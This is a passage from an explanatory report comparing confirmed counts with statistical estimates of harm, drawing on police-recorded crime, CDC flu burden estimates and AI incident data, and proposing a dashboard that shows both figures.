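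Better recording explains only part of the rise in recorded crime. The total grew from 4.2 million offences in 2014/15 to 6.6 million in the year to June 2025, according to LBC. The improvement that inspectors measured would have raised it only to about 4.9 million. Other changes also raised the total. From 2017 to 2023, for instance, police had to record two crimes instead of one in many cases involving stalking, harassment or coercive control. Some kinds of crime may also have increased.

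Francis and Walby note in *Conflicting trends in violent crime measured by police recorded crime* that both series have lost their official quality mark at some point. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) removed the mark from the police figures in 2014 because the underlying data might be unreliable. It suspended the survey's mark in 2022, after response rates fell, and restored it in 2024. OSR has also rejected the claim that police figures are more accurate because they represent recorded crimes.

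### Confirmed flu and estimated flu

CDC can't count everyone who catches flu, because many people never see a doctor or take a test. CDC's *Preliminary Estimated Flu Disease Burden 2025-2026 Flu Season* explains how the agency estimates the total. CDC starts with the number of hospital patients with laboratory-confirmed flu in a network that covers about 10% of the US population. It then adjusts for untested patients and infections that the tests missed, and multiplies the result by an earlier estimate of the number of illnesses per hospital stay.

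Suppose the network finds 100 confirmed patients per million people, hospitals test half of all flu patients, and the test detects 80% of infections. The corrected rate is 100 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) = 250 per million. At 80 illnesses per hospital stay, 20,000 people per million have been ill. That ratio is close to the one in CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026), which by late May estimated at least 32 million illnesses and 390,000 hospitalisations for the season, or about 82 illnesses per stay.

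Health officials use confirmed cases and estimated totals differently. Confirmed cases show which viruses are spreading, which an estimate of total cases cannot do. By 20 December 2025, CDC had analysed the genes of 275 samples of the season's main flu virus, H3N2, and found that 89.5% belonged to a single branch, subclade K. CDC also reports the deaths of individual children, eight by that date, alongside an estimate of at least 3,100 deaths at all ages. It uses the estimates to compare seasons, help officials prepare hospitals and inform its vaccination advice.

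A change in testing can change the confirmed rate even when the amount of illness stays the same. If the hospitals in the example test 62.5% of patients instead of half, the confirmed rate rises from 100 to 125 although nobody else has fallen ill. CDC doesn't have current testing data during a season, so it uses figures from past seasons, which here would produce an estimate of 312 instead of 250. CDC revises its estimates when it gets the season's actual testing data, and usually has final ones within two years.

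Early confirmed cases are also a poor guide to the season's total. Becker's Hospital Review's *How flu admissions compare to past seasons* lists confirmed hospitalisation rates up to week 41, in mid-October. Seasons with a rate of 0.2 per 100,000 at that point ended with between 280,000 and 710,000 estimated hospitalisations. In 2022–23 the early rate was five times as high, but the estimated total was 340,000. In October 2026 the rate reached 2.1, the highest in the list, before the CDC had published any estimate for the season.

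### The case for confirmed counts

Anyone can check, dispute or learn from the entries in a confirmed count. An estimate of 1.24 million victims of deepfake investment scams falls to 87,000 if the analyst counts only complaints that mention AI. Someone who wants a particular estimate can often find a defensible assumption that produces it, which is much harder to do with a count of 512 homicides.

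Records also make it easier to help victims, because an estimate of how many are unrecorded doesn't identify any of them. HMICFRS found that when police failed to record a crime, they were less likely to investigate it properly or protect the victim.

Critics reply that the people who keep the records can also manipulate them. HMICFRS began its inspections because of concern that performance targets were affecting how police recorded crime. The inspections then created the opposite pressure. OSR's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) describes police forces that would rather record a doubtful crime than risk failing an inspection.

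But an auditor can measure both errors from the files. Inspectors found that 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been recorded. They removed that share from the 5,309,536 crimes recorded in the year to March 2025, divided the rest by the recording rate of 94.8%, and concluded that police had left out about 285,000 reported crimes. This is the multiplier method, (C − F) ÷ p, with every term measured. Editors of AI incident databases could commission a similar audit of a random sample of accepted and rejected submissions, though it would miss harms that nobody submitted.

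### The case for estimates

If the only published figure is a confirmed count, many readers will treat unrecorded harm as zero, regardless of any caveats in the notes. According to ONS, fraud makes up almost half of the crimes in its crime survey's headline total, but victims reported only 12% of fraud and computer crimes to the police or the national fraud service in the year to March 2024. A government that relied on those reports would badly underestimate fraud.

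One objection to estimates is that a number built on guesses looks as precise as a measured one, and people repeat it without the caveats. Publishing a range helps, as does refusing to publish when the range is too wide. But ranges also get shortened to a single figure. Becker's gives 390,000 to 800,000 flu hospitalisations for 2025–26, while CDC's weekly summary said "at least" 390,000, which is correct but could easily be mistaken for the best estimate. Publishers should put both ends of the range in the headline.

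People can also use estimates politically. A campaign group can quote the top of a range and a company the bottom. Some campaigners told Mengesha and colleagues that evidence of increasing harm would make their case far more persuasive. Confirmed counts can be misused too. OSR had to step in after a week of public claims about crime, many of which relied solely on police records. A better protection is to choose the method before anyone knows the result, publish the calculations and give the work to an organisation with no stake in the answer.

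The hardest disagreement is over whether to wait for better data. Abraham and colleagues point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments used broad phases, such as acceleration and decline, to choose measures while case counts were still unreliable. If a harm doubles every year, a government that waits two years for a good survey will face four times as much of it. But acting on a wrong estimate also has drawbacks, and the phases that Abraham and colleagues derived from the AI Incident Database matched those from California's mandatory crash reports barely better than chance.

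A sensible compromise is to require stronger evidence for stronger responses. A rough estimate can justify an audit or a duty to measure the harm, because both are easy to reverse and produce better data. A ban or an expensive redesign usually needs firmer evidence, unless the possible harm is so severe that one confirmed case is enough.

### What users of incident data asked for

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk, 31 in video interviews and 11 in writing. They then surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultation. Many relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, and found it hard to tell whether a type of incident was becoming more common.

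Of the 44 survey respondents, 29 said better methods for tracking change over time were "greatly needed", and 42 would use results on a dashboard if they could trust them. They wanted reproducible methods, clear rules for what counts, open acknowledgement of bias and gaps, and consistency over time.

People in financial services wanted trends for their sector, which could support security reviews and insurance pricing. Government staff said even a lower bound would help with risk assessments. One safety researcher thought reproducible results could be cited in legal filings. Apart from the project's own aims, the most common request was for more incident data and better ways to filter and sort it.

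The consultation is weaker evidence of demand than these numbers suggest, because the method's developers ran it and most survey respondents had already heard them explain the method. People who make time for such an interview are probably more interested than their colleagues. The survey included nobody from healthcare or the media, and the published questions don't ask respondents to choose between a confirmed count and an estimate. People could also say yes to a free dashboard without committing to anything. The conditions for trust are more useful, since people had less reason to be polite about them.

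### A dashboard with both figures

A public dashboard could meet most of these requests by giving each type of harm one row, with the confirmed count and the estimate in separate columns. For self-driving cars in the United States, the 2025 row could contain:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Crashes on public roads that injured someone or damaged property |
| Confirmed count | 1,021 company reports to the road safety regulator |
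| Estimated total | 690–1,460 crashes |
| Exposure | 187 million miles (plausible range 125–280 million) |
| Change in crash rate since 2024 | Down by 17–42%, if the mileage is right |
| Warning | Narrower reporting rules from 16 June 2025 |
| Last revised | Mid-2026 |

The low estimate assumes that about a third of the reports were duplicates or did not describe a relevant crash, as researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found for 2024. The high estimate assumes that the new rules removed half of the reports that companies would otherwise have filed after 16 June. The range therefore starts below the confirmed count, which would surprise readers who treat such counts as a minimum. A link from the count to the individual reports would let them check for duplicates. The dashboard should also keep old versions of each row so users can tell a revision from a real change.

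In the row for deepfake investment scams, the count would be the 4,356 complaints to the FBI in 2025 that mentioned AI, labelled as allegations. The plausible totals, from 22,000 to 6.2 million victims, are too far apart to publish, so the estimate column should read "cannot be estimated". The exposure column should read the same. A blank cell or a zero could suggest there was nothing to find. The row could also list the missing evidence, such as the share of these scams that used AI.
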